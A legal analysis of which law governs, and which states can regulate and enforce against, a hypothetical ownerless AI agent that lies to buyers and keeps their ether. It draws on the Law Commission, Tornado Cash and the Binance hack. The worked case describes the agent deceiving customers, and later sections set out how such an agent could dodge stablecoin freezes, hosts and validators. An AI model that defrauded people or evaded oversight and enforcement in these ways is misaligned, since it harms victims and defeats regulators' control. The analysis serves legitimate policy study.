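The simplest answer is for the court to apply the law of its own country, which lawyers call the law of the forum. The judge already knows it, so nobody has to pay experts to explain foreign law. English courts already do this by default, as in *D'Aloia*, where nobody disputed that English law applied. The Law Commission (2025) points out that a judge who looked instead at where the Thai exchange acquired control of the tokens would have applied Thai law.

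English law is fairly ready for the task. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) records that the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act became law in December 2025. The Act confirms that an asset can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against somebody. German law generally reserves ownership for physical objects. According to the Law Commission, Chinese courts have refused to uphold cryptocurrency transactions on the ground that the transactions offend public order.

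Because the laws differ so much, a claimant can choose the result by choosing the court. Lehmann (2025), in *Digital Assets and PIL*, imagines two people in the UK transferring bitcoin to each other. People in the UK would be astonished if a foreign court somehow heard the case and applied its own rules.

The buyers would have good reason to shop around. Suppose that they can't reach the stablecoins, that they can trace all their payments into the ether, and that one court hears all three groups. They would receive:

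| Law for the ether | German buyers | English buyers | Texan buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's home law | $70,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| One law for everyone | $110,000 | $73,333 | $36,667 |

The top row again assumes that only English and Texas law give the buyers a property claim, so the Germans get what is left. Under any single law, the groups have the same kind of claim and share in proportion to their losses. The choice of law still matters because a personal claim under German law needs a person who owes the money. If nobody runs the agent, the buyers could get nothing under German law, whereas under English law they might own part of the ether and gain if its price rises.

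All three groups should therefore prefer a court in London to one in Berlin, and the English buyers would do best to sue in London alone, before the others do. Limits on jurisdiction make it harder for the German and Texan buyers to sue there.

The Law Commission doesn't want the law of the forum to apply automatically whenever the ordinary rules fail, because it thinks this would treat a worldwide dispute as a domestic one. It would keep forum law as a last resort. UNIDROIT is more open to forum law, since the fallback in its Principle 5 lets a state apply selected parts of its own law. In a reply to Lehmann, Emeric Prévost suggests that the cases that reach this fallback may be the same ones the Law Commission has in mind.

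### The Law Commission's "supranational" approach

Several countries can each have a strong enough link to a dispute to hear it, but the ordinary method of choosing a governing law has to select just one country's law. The Law Commission considered the options for a token that someone holds directly on a public blockchain and did not find a link that singled out one country. The holder of the private key is a weak basis for the choice because a key can be copied. In 2018 the Financial Markets Law Committee, a group that studies legal uncertainty in finance, suggested using the home of the person who wrote the original code, but admitted that it was hard to explain why that person should matter if they no longer ran the system.

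Applying the law of the country with the least weak connection to the case would also be risky, because that country might ban the token or deny that anyone can own it, which would invalidate a deal that both sides had made honestly. The Law Commission believes that people in this market care less about knowing which law applies than about knowing that it will uphold legitimate transactions.

It also considered looser rules. If a rule names a particular link and falls back on the law of the country with the closest connection, courts will use the fallback in nearly all of these cases. Telling judges to apply "the most appropriate law" gives them no guidance, and a list of factors, as in the American *Restatement*, may still not point to one country.

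The Law Commission therefore proposed in June 2025 that English judges should stop looking for a single governing law in omniterritorial cases and instead develop special rules, case by case, to reach a just outcome. It calls this the supranational approach. English public policy and mandatory rules would still limit what judges could decide.

Its example concerns Frank, an Austrian who uses a decentralised trading protocol with no known operator. A smart contract transfers his tokens to another user, Dan, who lives in England. Frank sues to get them back. Erin, in France, has a paper copy of the private key to one of the tokens and claims that token as security. Under the ordinary rule, the judge would have to decide where the tokens "were" when Dan and Erin acquired their interests. Under the proposal, she could weigh:

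- what the protocol's white paper (the document describing how it works) and website told users
- the property laws that the parties rely on, together with English property law
- the fact that Frank and Dan chose to join the network and Erin did not
- any harm to Erin or to other users, including from the precedent
- whether the court's order would have any effect
- the general aims of property law, such as certainty for outsiders

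Here, the protocol is evidence of what its users could legitimately expect. The Law Commission compares this to a Rome II provision on safety rules. Under that provision, a court applying English law to a car accident in France can take the French speed limit into account without applying French law to the claim.

It did not propose a statute, partly because no such case had yet come before the English courts. It also doubted that such an open standard would ever suit legislation, and thought judges could develop the standard as disputes arose.

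The proposal is still provisional. In June 2026 the Law Commission was analysing the responses to its consultation and intended to publish its final report that year, but none appears to have come out by early December. The annual report describes the approach as one for cases in which courts cannot identify a single governing law. The consultation paper also covered cases in which they could identify one but the choice would be arbitrary. The difference may only be because the annual report's summary is short, but a narrower version would be easier to defend.

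Most of the factors would favour the buyers. Ethereum's users know that its payments are final, but the agent lied to the buyers before they paid, and nobody can legitimately expect to keep money obtained by lying. English and Texas law may both recognise a trust, so a judge might well give all the buyers a shared property right, even though German law would not. If the agent had paid its Finnish host in ether and the host knew nothing of the fraud, the judge would probably protect the host, much as she might protect Erin. The difficult factor is whether an order would work, because nobody within the court's reach is known to be able to move the ether.

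The judge may never weigh these factors, because the court would apply English law to the English buyers' claim by default if nobody appeared to argue for another law. The new approach would matter mainly if somebody contested the claim, such as another group of victims or a host that had accepted payment in ether.

### Criticism of the proposal

Uglješa Grušić, writing for EAPIL, doubts that English judges could use the approach without a statute. Rome I is legislation, and he does not see how judges could set it aside just because its result looked arbitrary. He also objects that the new rules do not exist yet. The Law Commission has spent years explaining how English law applies to smart contracts, digital assets and DAOs, and would now ask judges to set that law aside in some of the same cases.

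The point about Rome I seems right for contracts but weaker for the ether, because English judges created the rule that the law of an object's location decides who owns it, and a sufficiently senior court could change that rule. Tort claims hardly need the new approach, because the place of damage usually determines which law applies.

Lehmann coined the word "omniterritorial" to argue that a blockchain is present in every state, so any state may regulate it. The Law Commission uses it to argue that no state's private law fits. Lehmann also thinks "supranational" is a misleading name, since English judges would be making English law, French or Chinese judges would make something different, and no higher court could reconcile their rulings. The claimant's choice of court would decide which rules applied, which would invite the same forum shopping as applying the law of the forum.

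Gilles Cuniberti, in a reply to Lehmann, notes a precedent for this in France, where judges treat agreements to arbitrate international disputes as subject to no national law and have developed their own rules for them. Lehmann thinks this helped make France a successful centre for arbitration, but almost no other country followed. Adrian Briggs, another critic, would prefer a specialist court within the High Court that could publish its own rules, which would at least let people read them before they traded.

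Yüksel Ripley (2025), in *“Supranational Approach” to the Conflict of Laws in England and Wales*, asks how a judge should decide what is just. The parties' legitimate expectations may not help much, because people often go to court because they expected different things. She also finds it unclear why the Law Commission gives a token a location when deciding which court can hear a case but not when choosing the law. The need to choose a single governing law explains some of that difference, but not why the Commission's paper overlooks her own candidate, the home of the last known holder.

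She developed this suggestion with Alisdair MacPherson in a response to the consultation, *Law Commission of England and Wales Consultation on Digital Assets* (Yüksel Ripley and MacPherson, 2025). They prefer the last known holder's home to the owner's, because ownership is usually what the parties dispute. They also see nothing in the existing rules to stop a judge from considering a protocol's terms, so judges don't need a new method to do that. The Law Society of Scotland (2025) aligned its response with theirs.

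The trade association CryptoUK, a group of law firms and a society of inheritance specialists also wanted a fixed rule. They supported the law of the place where the person who controls the private key lives, because they value having the same answer for tax and inheritance. That rule would work for most people who hold their own tokens, but not for the agent's ether unless someone finds the key holder. The Financial Markets Law Committee has proposed a sequence of rules that includes the last known controller's location and, if nobody can identify that person, the last known transferor's. For the agent's ether, the transferors are the buyers, so the court would again face their three laws. Taylor Wessing's *The case for legal certainty in digital assets* (2025) reports the committee's warning that, without a clear rule, Britain could lose business to countries that have one and lenders may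 be less willing to accept tokens as collateral.

Global Digital Finance gave the proposal qualified support. It agreed that extreme decentralisation can defeat the ordinary rules, but worried that foreign courts might refuse to recognise judgments based on the new approach. It also feared that relying on users' expectations would favour sophisticated traders, who can influence a protocol's terms, over ordinary customers. The association asked for statutory criteria to limit judges' discretion, which is hard to reconcile with its view that legislation would be premature.

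Predictability matters less to fraud victims than to banks, because victims don't plan for fraud. But the uncertainty would still hurt the buyers, who would have to fund litigation over a $220,000 claim that might go to the Supreme Court and make new law.

### The blockchain's own rules

Aaron Wright and Primavera De Filippi coined the term "lex cryptographia" in 2015 for rules that smart contracts and decentralised organisations administer themselves. The term is often linked to the slogan "code is law", which in its extreme form means that whatever the code does is correct and nobody needs a court. Wright and De Filippi's own view was more moderate. As the Law Commission notes, they thought blockchains would shift the balance between law and technology but were unlikely to replace governments.

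For the agent's ether, the extreme version gives a quick and terrible answer. Ethereum checks only the private key, so the agent keeps everything.

Even Ethereum's users have not always accepted such results. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, the investment fund described earlier, and took ether worth about $50 million. The code had allowed every step, and someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was therefore theirs. The following month most of the network adopted a software change that returned the ether to the investors. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. A judge who asked what Ethereum's users legitimately expect would find evidence on both sides, because users expect the code to run as written but know that the community once overrode it after a very large theft. A $300,000 fraud is unlikely to prompt another change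 like this.

De Filippi later wrote with Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers about the tension between this "rule of code" and the rule of law, stressing that blockchains still depend on people who decide what the code should be. That is a serious problem for treating code as law, since nobody elected those people and a victim cannot appeal to them. Code can apply one rule to everybody, but it does so whether or not a seller lied.

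The usual justification for holding people to a protocol's rules is that they consented to them, and the buyers did choose to use a smart contract. But they agreed that Ethereum would carry out their payments, not that a fraudster could keep the money. Victims who never joined the network consented to nothing, as would be the case if an agent drained a company's bank account and turned the money into ether. Erin is a milder case, since she accepted a key on paper without becoming a user of the network.

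English courts can already take private rules into account without treating them as law. In *Halpern v Halpern* (2007), the Court of Appeal, like the French courts, refused to let Jewish law govern a contract, but held that it could help a judge interpret one. The Law Commission rejects "code is law" and would use protocols in much the same limited way. That seems right for the ether, because the code is good evidence of how a payment happened but not of who should have the money.

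### Arbitration

Unlike judges, arbitrators can decide a dispute by standards other than a country's law if the parties agree, under section 46 of England's Arbitration Act 1996. The parties could choose a protocol's rules, for example, or simple fairness. Arbitrators can therefore lawfully do much of what critics say English judges cannot. More than 170 states have also joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards.

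Some services resolve disputes on a blockchain. On Kleros, one of the best known, people deposit tokens to become eligible as jurors. The software picks a few at random, and they read the evidence online and vote. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their deposit. If the disputed money is locked in a suitable smart contract, the contract pays the winner automatically.

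Guillaume and Riva see on-chain jury systems as a form of justice suited to DAOs that state courts do not recognise. The jurors need no proof that a party is a legal person, and the contract pays out without a bailiff having to collect the money. These features would also let an agent submit evidence, and let the contract pay out against it, whether or not any country recognised the agent as a party.

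Somebody has to agree to arbitration in advance, and the agent's smart contract contains no arbitration clause. If the agent accepted arbitration now, its acceptance might bind a hidden deployer. If nobody runs the agent, no person has agreed and no one can sign for it. An award would then name a party that does not legally exist, and a state court would have good reason to refuse to enforce it. If the German buyers bought as consumers, German law also requires them to sign an arbitration agreement by hand or with a secure electronic signature, so clicking a button to pay is not enough.

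Automatic payment doesn't help either, because the ether is in the agent's own wallet. Even if Kleros's jurors voted unanimously for the buyers, the ether would stay there. The system works when both sides lock up the money before they trade, but a dishonest seller will avoid doing that unless buyers insist.

Arbitrators' decisions also bind only the people who agreed to arbitration. Arbitrators could settle what a known seller owes a buyer, but not whether the Finnish host or another victim has a better right to the same ether. Another weakness is that jurors are paid for predicting how the others will vote, which usually favours the obvious answer and may punish a juror who has noticed a subtle lie.

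State courts can still use such decisions when real people have agreed to them. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant after the arbitrator had adopted the verdict of Kleros's jurors. The dispute did not involve a program or an unidentifiable party.

### How often a case gets this far

Courts are likely to see very few cases that the ordinary rules cannot resolve. The Law Commission had found none in the English courts by June 2025, though stakeholders expected some. Yüksel Ripley and MacPherson think such cases may take time to reach the Scottish courts, partly because it is hard to sue unknown defendants in Scotland. Global Digital Finance questions whether many disputes are truly omniterritorial. A ledger's users are usually people or companies in particular places, even if the ledger itself is everywhere. The association would treat a dispute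 between two ordinary companies that traded on a decentralised platform differently from one between two DAOs with no link to any country.

The ruling on Zhimin Qian's bitcoin, reported by Law360, supports that view because the court settled on one country's law even though bitcoin is the standard example of an asset without a location.

Disputes over ownerless agents will raise this problem more often than ordinary crypto disputes do, because one party's home is missing. Most of the worked case does not raise it, however. The buyers' tort claims have a place of damage, and the $180,000 in stablecoins probably has an issuer. The remaining question is who owns the ether, which makes up 55% of the wallet. The last known holder of the ether that the buyers can trace to their own payments is a buyer with an address. Applying three laws is inconvenient, but each has a real connection with the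 person who lost the money. A judge who finds this unworkable would do better to apply her own law openly than to invent a new one for a sum of this size.

If nobody can identify the last known holder of the $100,000 of ether left after repaying every buyer, she may have to apply her own law to it.

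## Which states may regulate the agent and what they can enforce

If the agent's trading service needed a licence, it broke rules that financial regulators in Germany, Britain and the United States can enforce without waiting for the buyers to sue for their money. A regulator would first have to check that international law lets its state regulate what the agent does, and then find a way to make somebody obey the rules.

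### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers call the right to make rules prescriptive jurisdiction and the power to carry them out enforcement jurisdiction. The classic case is the *Lotus*, decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1927. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no right to judge what a Frenchman did aboard a French ship. The court found no rule against the prosecution, since the harm had happened on a Turkish ship. But it added that a state may not use its power inside another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey, but it could not have sent police to France to arrest him.

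The same limit applies online. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and used them to download files from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against the FBI agent. A German regulator that broke into the AI agent's machine in Singapore would risk a similar reaction from Singapore.

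The right to make rules is worth less if nobody obeys them. Hu and Rong borrow a distinction from the political scientist Stephen Krasner between authority, which is a right that others recognise, and control, which may rest on force or technology alone. Krasner thinks a long loss of control can erode authority too.

### Which grounds an ownerless agent satisfies

Territory is the most widely accepted basis for a state to make rules. Finland and Singapore can regulate what runs on machines inside their borders, regardless of who rents them. Germany, Britain and the United States can argue that part of the fraud happened in their territory, because the buyers read the lie and paid there.

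Many states also claim the right to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. American courts have done so since *Alcoa* (1945), which concerned an agreement among foreign aluminium producers to limit their sales. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of this principle in *Intel* (2017), for effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A $50,000 loss in Texas is hardly substantial in that sense, so the United States would have a stronger claim based on the part of the fraud that took place there.

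States may also regulate their own nationals anywhere. An agent has no nationality, since it is neither a human nor a company. Its deployer will have one, but a state can't rely on that nationality until it identifies the deployer. Some states base jurisdiction on the victim's nationality instead. French criminal law covers imprisonable offences committed abroad against French citizens, although other countries tend to accept this ground more readily for terrorism than for fraud.

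| Ground | What it needs | The worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Part of the conduct inside the state | Germany, Britain, the United States; Finland and Singapore for the machines |
| Effects | Substantial harm inside the state | Arguable for the same three countries as the losses |
| Nationality of the wrongdoer | A person or company with that nationality | Unknown, and there may be nobody |
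| Nationality of the victim | A victim with that nationality | Possible, but disputed for ordinary fraud |
| Protection of the state | An attack on the state itself, such as forging its currency | No |
| Universal jurisdiction | A crime such as piracy, genocide or torture | No |

An agent that attacked a central bank's payment system would satisfy the protective ground, whoever had released it. Swindling private customers doesn't.

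Lehmann's view that any state may regulate a blockchain would add many more states to the list. That view seems too broad for the worked case. The American Law Institute's most recent restatement of foreign relations law requires a state to have a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. A copy of Ethereum's ledger on a computer in Peru is a very weak connection to a fraud on people in Munich.

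Even so, at least five countries have a good claim to regulate some part of what the agent did. None has an exclusive claim, and international law has no general rule for ranking them. Overlapping claims are normal for online business, and a company that sells in forty countries may have to follow forty sets of consumer law. Companies usually complain that too many regulators interfere, but with an ownerless agent the more likely problem is that no regulator acts, because each sees a modest local loss, no defendant and a good chance that another regulator will deal with it.

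### Stateless ships

The law of the sea has long dealt with objects that move between countries and belong to none. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly, and on the high seas normally only that state can stop it. However, under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any state's warship may board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience counts as having no nationality.

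The convention does not specify what the boarding state may do next, and lawyers disagree about it. American courts hold that any state may seize a stateless ship and prosecute the people aboard, even if neither has any link with that state. In *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982), which concerned foreign crews carrying marijuana, a federal appeals court called such ships "international pariahs". The Privy Council in London had reasoned similarly in *Molvan v Attorney-General for Palestine* (1948), which concerned a ship full of Jewish migrants that the Royal Navy had stopped on the high seas. It reasoned that the seizure had not wronged any state because the ship had no flag.

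The opposing view is that Article 110 allows a navy to visit the ship to find out what it is. To go further, a state would need its own link to the ship, such as a cargo of drugs bound for its coast. Supporters also point out that the crew have nationalities even if the ship does not, and that the crew members' governments may object to the arrests.

The comparison between an ownerless agent and a stateless ship holds in one respect, since no government is likely to protest on the agent's behalf if another country freezes its assets. If the comparison held fully, any state could act against the agent on the American view, while on the narrower view only states with a link to it could, which would be roughly the five countries above.

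The analogy to stateless ships fails on the point that matters most for enforcement, which is territory. Boarding a ship on the high seas does not intrude on any state's territory, but each of the agent's machines is in some country, and foreign police need that country's permission to touch it. Boarding a ship also gives the navy the cargo, whereas seizing the machine in Finland would give the Finnish police a copy of a program and probably none of the ether. Finally, a ship without a nationality has failed to register as ships are supposed to, but an agent without one has not evaded anything, because no state offers a nationality to AI agents.

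### Rules addressed to an operator

States with the right to regulate an agent mostly do so by imposing duties on the people around it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that every major framework for governing AI assumes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator. It divides the resulting problem into an "accountability gap", where the regulator can't find anyone to address, and an "incapacitation gap", where it can find someone but that person can't change the running system.

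The EU's AI Act of 2024 fits that description. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its authority, except for private purposes. The Act's wider term "operator" adds importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives, who are also people or organisations. So if the law requires the worked agent to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, the duty falls on a provider nobody can identify. If another agent wrote and launched the program, there may be no provider at all. Hu and Rong add that even the Act's exemptions for open-source models presuppose an identifiable provider, and do not mention pseudonymous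 developers or agents that support themselves.

The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, explicitly addresses services that have no operator. Under recital 22, it covers services that a person performs, provides or controls "directly or indirectly", even if part of the service is decentralised, but excludes those provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". The regulation doesn't define "fully decentralised", and a recital only explains a law's purpose.

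A hidden deployer who controls the agent in the worked example is subject to MiCA and has probably broken it by operating without authorisation. If nobody controls the agent, a lawyer could argue that the service is exempt under the recital, though the agent itself looks much like an intermediary. Either way, the German regulator has nobody to fine. The recital also gives deployers a reason to give up control, an attraction that Ooki DAO's founder described on his public call.

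The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sets anti-money-laundering rules in the United States. According to Allen and colleagues, its 2013 guidance separated ordinary "users" of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators", and required only the last two to register as money transmitters. An agent that sells its own service and spends the proceeds on rent looks like a user.

In 2019, FinCEN compared decentralised applications with cash machines for cryptocurrency, and said that if one transmits money, the definition of a money transmitter applies to the application, its owners or operators, or both. On its face, that lets a regulator treat a program as the regulated party. But a money transmitter has to register, appoint a compliance officer and report suspicious customers, and if an ownerless program does none of this, the regulator has nobody to punish.

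### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, though not an AI agent, is the best test so far of what a determined state can do about code that nobody controls. It is a set of smart contracts, launched on Ethereum in 2019, that pool deposits from many users and let each user withdraw to a new address, so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020, after a public procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers, its developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts.

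In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Six users, including Joseph Van Loon, sued with funding from the exchange Coinbase. They said they wanted privacy for lawful payments.

The main statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash was an organisation made up of its founders, developers and DAO, and that the smart contracts were its property. A federal judge in Texas agreed in 2023.

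In November 2024 a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes being able to keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with the unchangeable contracts. The developers can't withdraw them, and North Koreans could keep using them even while the sanctions were in force. The court also rejected the fallback arguments that the code was a contract or a service, because there was no second party to agree with and the code was only a tool. The judges accepted that this left a gap in the law but said that Congress would have to fill it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the trial court declared them unlawful the following month.

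The ruling would probably give an ownerless agent only partial protection from American sanctions. It would probably protect the agent's smart contract if nobody can alter it, but not the agent's money. Whoever holds the private key to some ether can exclude everyone else from it, whereas the court found that nobody could exclude others from the code. To block the money, the Treasury would still have to show a foreign interest in it, which the same statute requires. A hidden deployer living outside the United States would supply one. If the agent has no deployer, the only foreign interest in the wallet may belong to the foreign buyers, and blocking their property would probably not help them.

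### The prosecutions of Storm and Pertsev

Governments have had more success against the people who created the code. Roman Storm, one of the three founders, lives in the United States. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on both. Much of their case concerned things the founders had kept control of, such as the website most customers used to reach the contracts.

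Dutch authorities had arrested another founder, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for helping to launder $1.2 billion over about three years, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. The judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that criminals were depositing stolen ether, according to a translated passage quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*.

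That standard could apply well beyond mixers. A deployer who releases an agent with instructions to earn money, and takes no interest in how it does so, may have accepted a significant chance of crime. The standard could not apply to someone who only published model weights, unless the court thought crime was a likely enough result.

Pertsev appealed, and Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal* reports that he could leave prison in the meantime. After an American court ruled for Tornado Cash's users, one of his lawyers told DL News, for *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling*, that she would consider using the decision. It may not help him much. *Van Loon* is about who owns the code, and his trial was about what he knew when he ran the project. His appeal was still under discussion at Dutch Blockchain Week in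 2026, where his lawyer Judith de Boer described the main question as whether a software developer can be criminally liable, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*

Someone who personally runs a mixer and holds the customers' coins is easier to convict. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, Bitcoin Fog's operator. The judges accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service and found his conduct sufficiently connected to Washington, where the government had tried him.

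None of these cases shut down Tornado Cash. Hu and Rong cite it as an example of their incapacitation gap because its contracts kept working after Pertsev was sentenced. In October 2026, the thief behind the largest crypto theft on record used Tornado Cash to fund one of the wallets for the attack, according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026).

### Companies that can freeze the money

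A state that cannot command the agent may still be able to command a control point, a person or company within its reach that can freeze, block or switch off something the agent needs. The theft from the exchange Binance tested many of these control points within a few hours.

On 29 October 2026 the attacker emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, two companies that trace crypto payments, blame a North Korean hacking unit, while North Korea denies any involvement. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) collects TRM's record of what happened next. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main transfers. Circle froze $823 million of its own stablecoin, USDC, three minutes later. The position by half past midnight, London time, was roughly this:

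| Asset | Who could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| USDT | Tether | About $1.77 billion frozen |
| USDC | Circle | About $825 million frozen |
| RLUSD, Ripple's stablecoin | Ripple | $40.5 million frozen; the attacker had already sold $48 million |
| XRP, a coin that Ripple cannot freeze | Nobody | About $296 million left with the attacker |
| Ether and ARB tokens on Arbitrum | Arbitrum's Security Council | About $30 million taken from the attacker |
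| Other ether and bitcoin | Nobody | About $2.4 billion left with the attacker |

In all, companies stopped about 42 cents of every stolen dollar. For the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the figure was about 3 cents. Novaknown attributes the difference to the type of asset stolen, which in Bybit's case was almost entirely ether. Effort does not explain the gap, because the FBI had asked private companies to help within days of the theft, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

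The Arbitrum entry is an exception to the rule that nobody can freeze ether. Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum, and its Security Council is a committee with emergency powers. *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (Basis Desk, 2026) explains that the council temporarily changed the contract connecting the two networks, which let it send transactions from the attacker's wallet without the private key. The council had also used its powers in April, when it froze $70 million after a theft from a project called KelpDAO (Miller, 2026, *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million After Hack by Lazarus Group*). The council can therefore take ether on Arbitrum, though not on Ethereum itself, and a court might be able to find the council's members.

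Freezing tokens stops them from moving but does not return the money to anyone, and the issuer keeps the dollars backing them and the interest. Two weeks after the theft, an American judge let the government seize $1.2 billion, according to the Dutch site CryptoHow's *Binance-hack* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), citing figures from the tracing firm Elliptic, reports that companies had frozen $2.85 billion by 22 November and that Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered. One of Binance's founders promised that the company would cover every loss, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026), but an ownerless agent has no such company behind it to repay victims.

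A quick freeze can also lock the wrong people's funds. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, writes that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. An issuer that has to act within the hour probably can't avoid some errors, which gives courts a good reason to review a freeze soon afterwards.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it. Hu and Rong argue that where the law has nobody to address, governments should build limits into the technology itself. The ability to freeze a stablecoin is such a limit, but it works only because a company operates the stablecoin and a state can give that company orders.

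### How an agent could avoid a freeze

The Binance attacker knew that the stablecoins were vulnerable because their issuers could freeze them. According to Chainalysis, the attacker moved $500 million of them into one wallet and swapped $325 million for $285 million in ether over nearly 20 minutes. *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) treats the loss of about 12% as the price of getting money beyond an issuer's power to freeze it. The attacker also deposited $60 million of USDT with Aave, an automated lending service, and borrowed 19,760 ether (about $46 million) against it. If the loan is never repaid, the effect is the same as swapping USDT for ether, which nobody can freeze.

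The agent in the worked example would pay much less to convert its stablecoins. The attacker got a bad price by selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in a hurry, but the agent could sell its $180,000 of stablecoins for ether in a single transaction at close to the market price. An agent that understood its position would hold only the stablecoins it needed that week for suppliers who insist on them.

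Exchanges matter when somebody wants to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that further recovery from the Binance theft depends on finding funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). The risk of seizure is a serious obstacle for a hidden deployer who wants ordinary money, but an agent with no deployer may never use an exchange. The company that rents it a machine probably will, because it has to pay its staff and electricity bill and so needs to sell the ether it receives. A regulator could tell exchanges to refuse ether that came from the agent's wallet.

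Automated trading services are harder to use as control points because many have no operator who checks customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack* say that such services can help thieves move assets beyond the reach of freezing powers, a risk that Britain is reviewing. Some services can freeze markets, as Aave did with the affected ones after the attacker's loan, but by then the ether was gone.

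### Hosts and validators

Finland and Singapore can order the two known hosts to switch off their machines, even if the agent runs in a sealed processor. The third machine, in an unknown country, would keep running. Hu and Rong point out that an agent under pressure from one host can move to home computers or to networks where anybody may rent out a machine.

Switching off the machines could also hurt the victims. If the only copy of the private key is inside the Finnish machine's sealed processor, cutting the power might make the ether permanently inaccessible. Investigators should first ask the host to keep the machine running but disconnect it from the internet, if it can. That would prevent the agent from spending anything while an expert finds out whether the key exists anywhere else.

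Validators are the people and companies that check Ethereum's transactions and add them to the ledger in blocks. A state could forbid validators in its territory to process payments from the agent's wallet. Something similar happened after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, when many of the intermediaries that pass finished blocks to validators began leaving out its transactions. At the peak, in November 2022, about 79% of new blocks came through intermediaries that followed the sanctions.

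If 79% of blocks exclude a payment, it is delayed by only about a minute on average. Each new block still has a 21% chance of accepting it, so the sender waits for about five blocks, and Ethereum added a block every 12 seconds. To stop the payment, nearly every validator in the world would have to refuse it and also reject blocks from validators that accepted it. Governments have never organised anything like that, and they would be unlikely to start with a $300,000 fraud.

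| Control point | What it can do to the agent | How the agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze $180,000, and perhaps replace it for the buyers | Swap the stablecoins for ether first |
| Exchange | Freeze whatever arrives there | Pay suppliers directly in ether |
| Host | Disconnect one machine | Run copies elsewhere |
| Validators | Delay a payment | Wait |

### What recognition abroad adds

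Suppose the English buyers win a judgment in London against the unknown person who released the agent. To enforce it against a stablecoin issuer in New York, or against a flat that the releaser turns out to own in Helsinki, they must either get a court there to recognise it or start again under local law.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 helps with enforcing an English judgment in Finland. It has applied in most of the EU since 2023 and in the United Kingdom since July 2025. Members must enforce each other's civil judgments, but only if the case meets one of a list of conditions. The usual ones are that the defendant lived in the country that gave the judgment or agreed to its courts' jurisdiction, and an unknown releaser has done neither. The condition for torts covers injury and damage to physical property, not purely financial loss through deceit. A contract claim has a better chance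 if the seller had to perform in England, although the releaser could reply that the business had no purposeful and substantial connection with England.

The convention also lets a court refuse to enforce a judgment if the defendant did not receive the papers in time to prepare a defence. A judge in Helsinki might well hesitate if the papers were served as an NFT sent to a wallet that nobody may have been monitoring.

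Singapore is outside the convention, and the United States has signed it but not ratified it. Courts in both countries generally require the foreign court to have had personal jurisdiction over the defendant. For an English judgment, Singapore courts usually take this to mean that the defendant was in England or took part in the case there. Many common-law courts will also accept a foreign ruling about a thing that was in the foreign country at the time, but applying this rule to a token again raises the question of where the token is.

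The Hague convention doesn't cover freezing orders made before trial, but the buyers need the freeze long before they have a judgment. An issuer that does business in London may obey an English order to stay on good terms with the courts there. Otherwise, the buyers should apply directly to a court where the issuer is based, which could enforce its own order.

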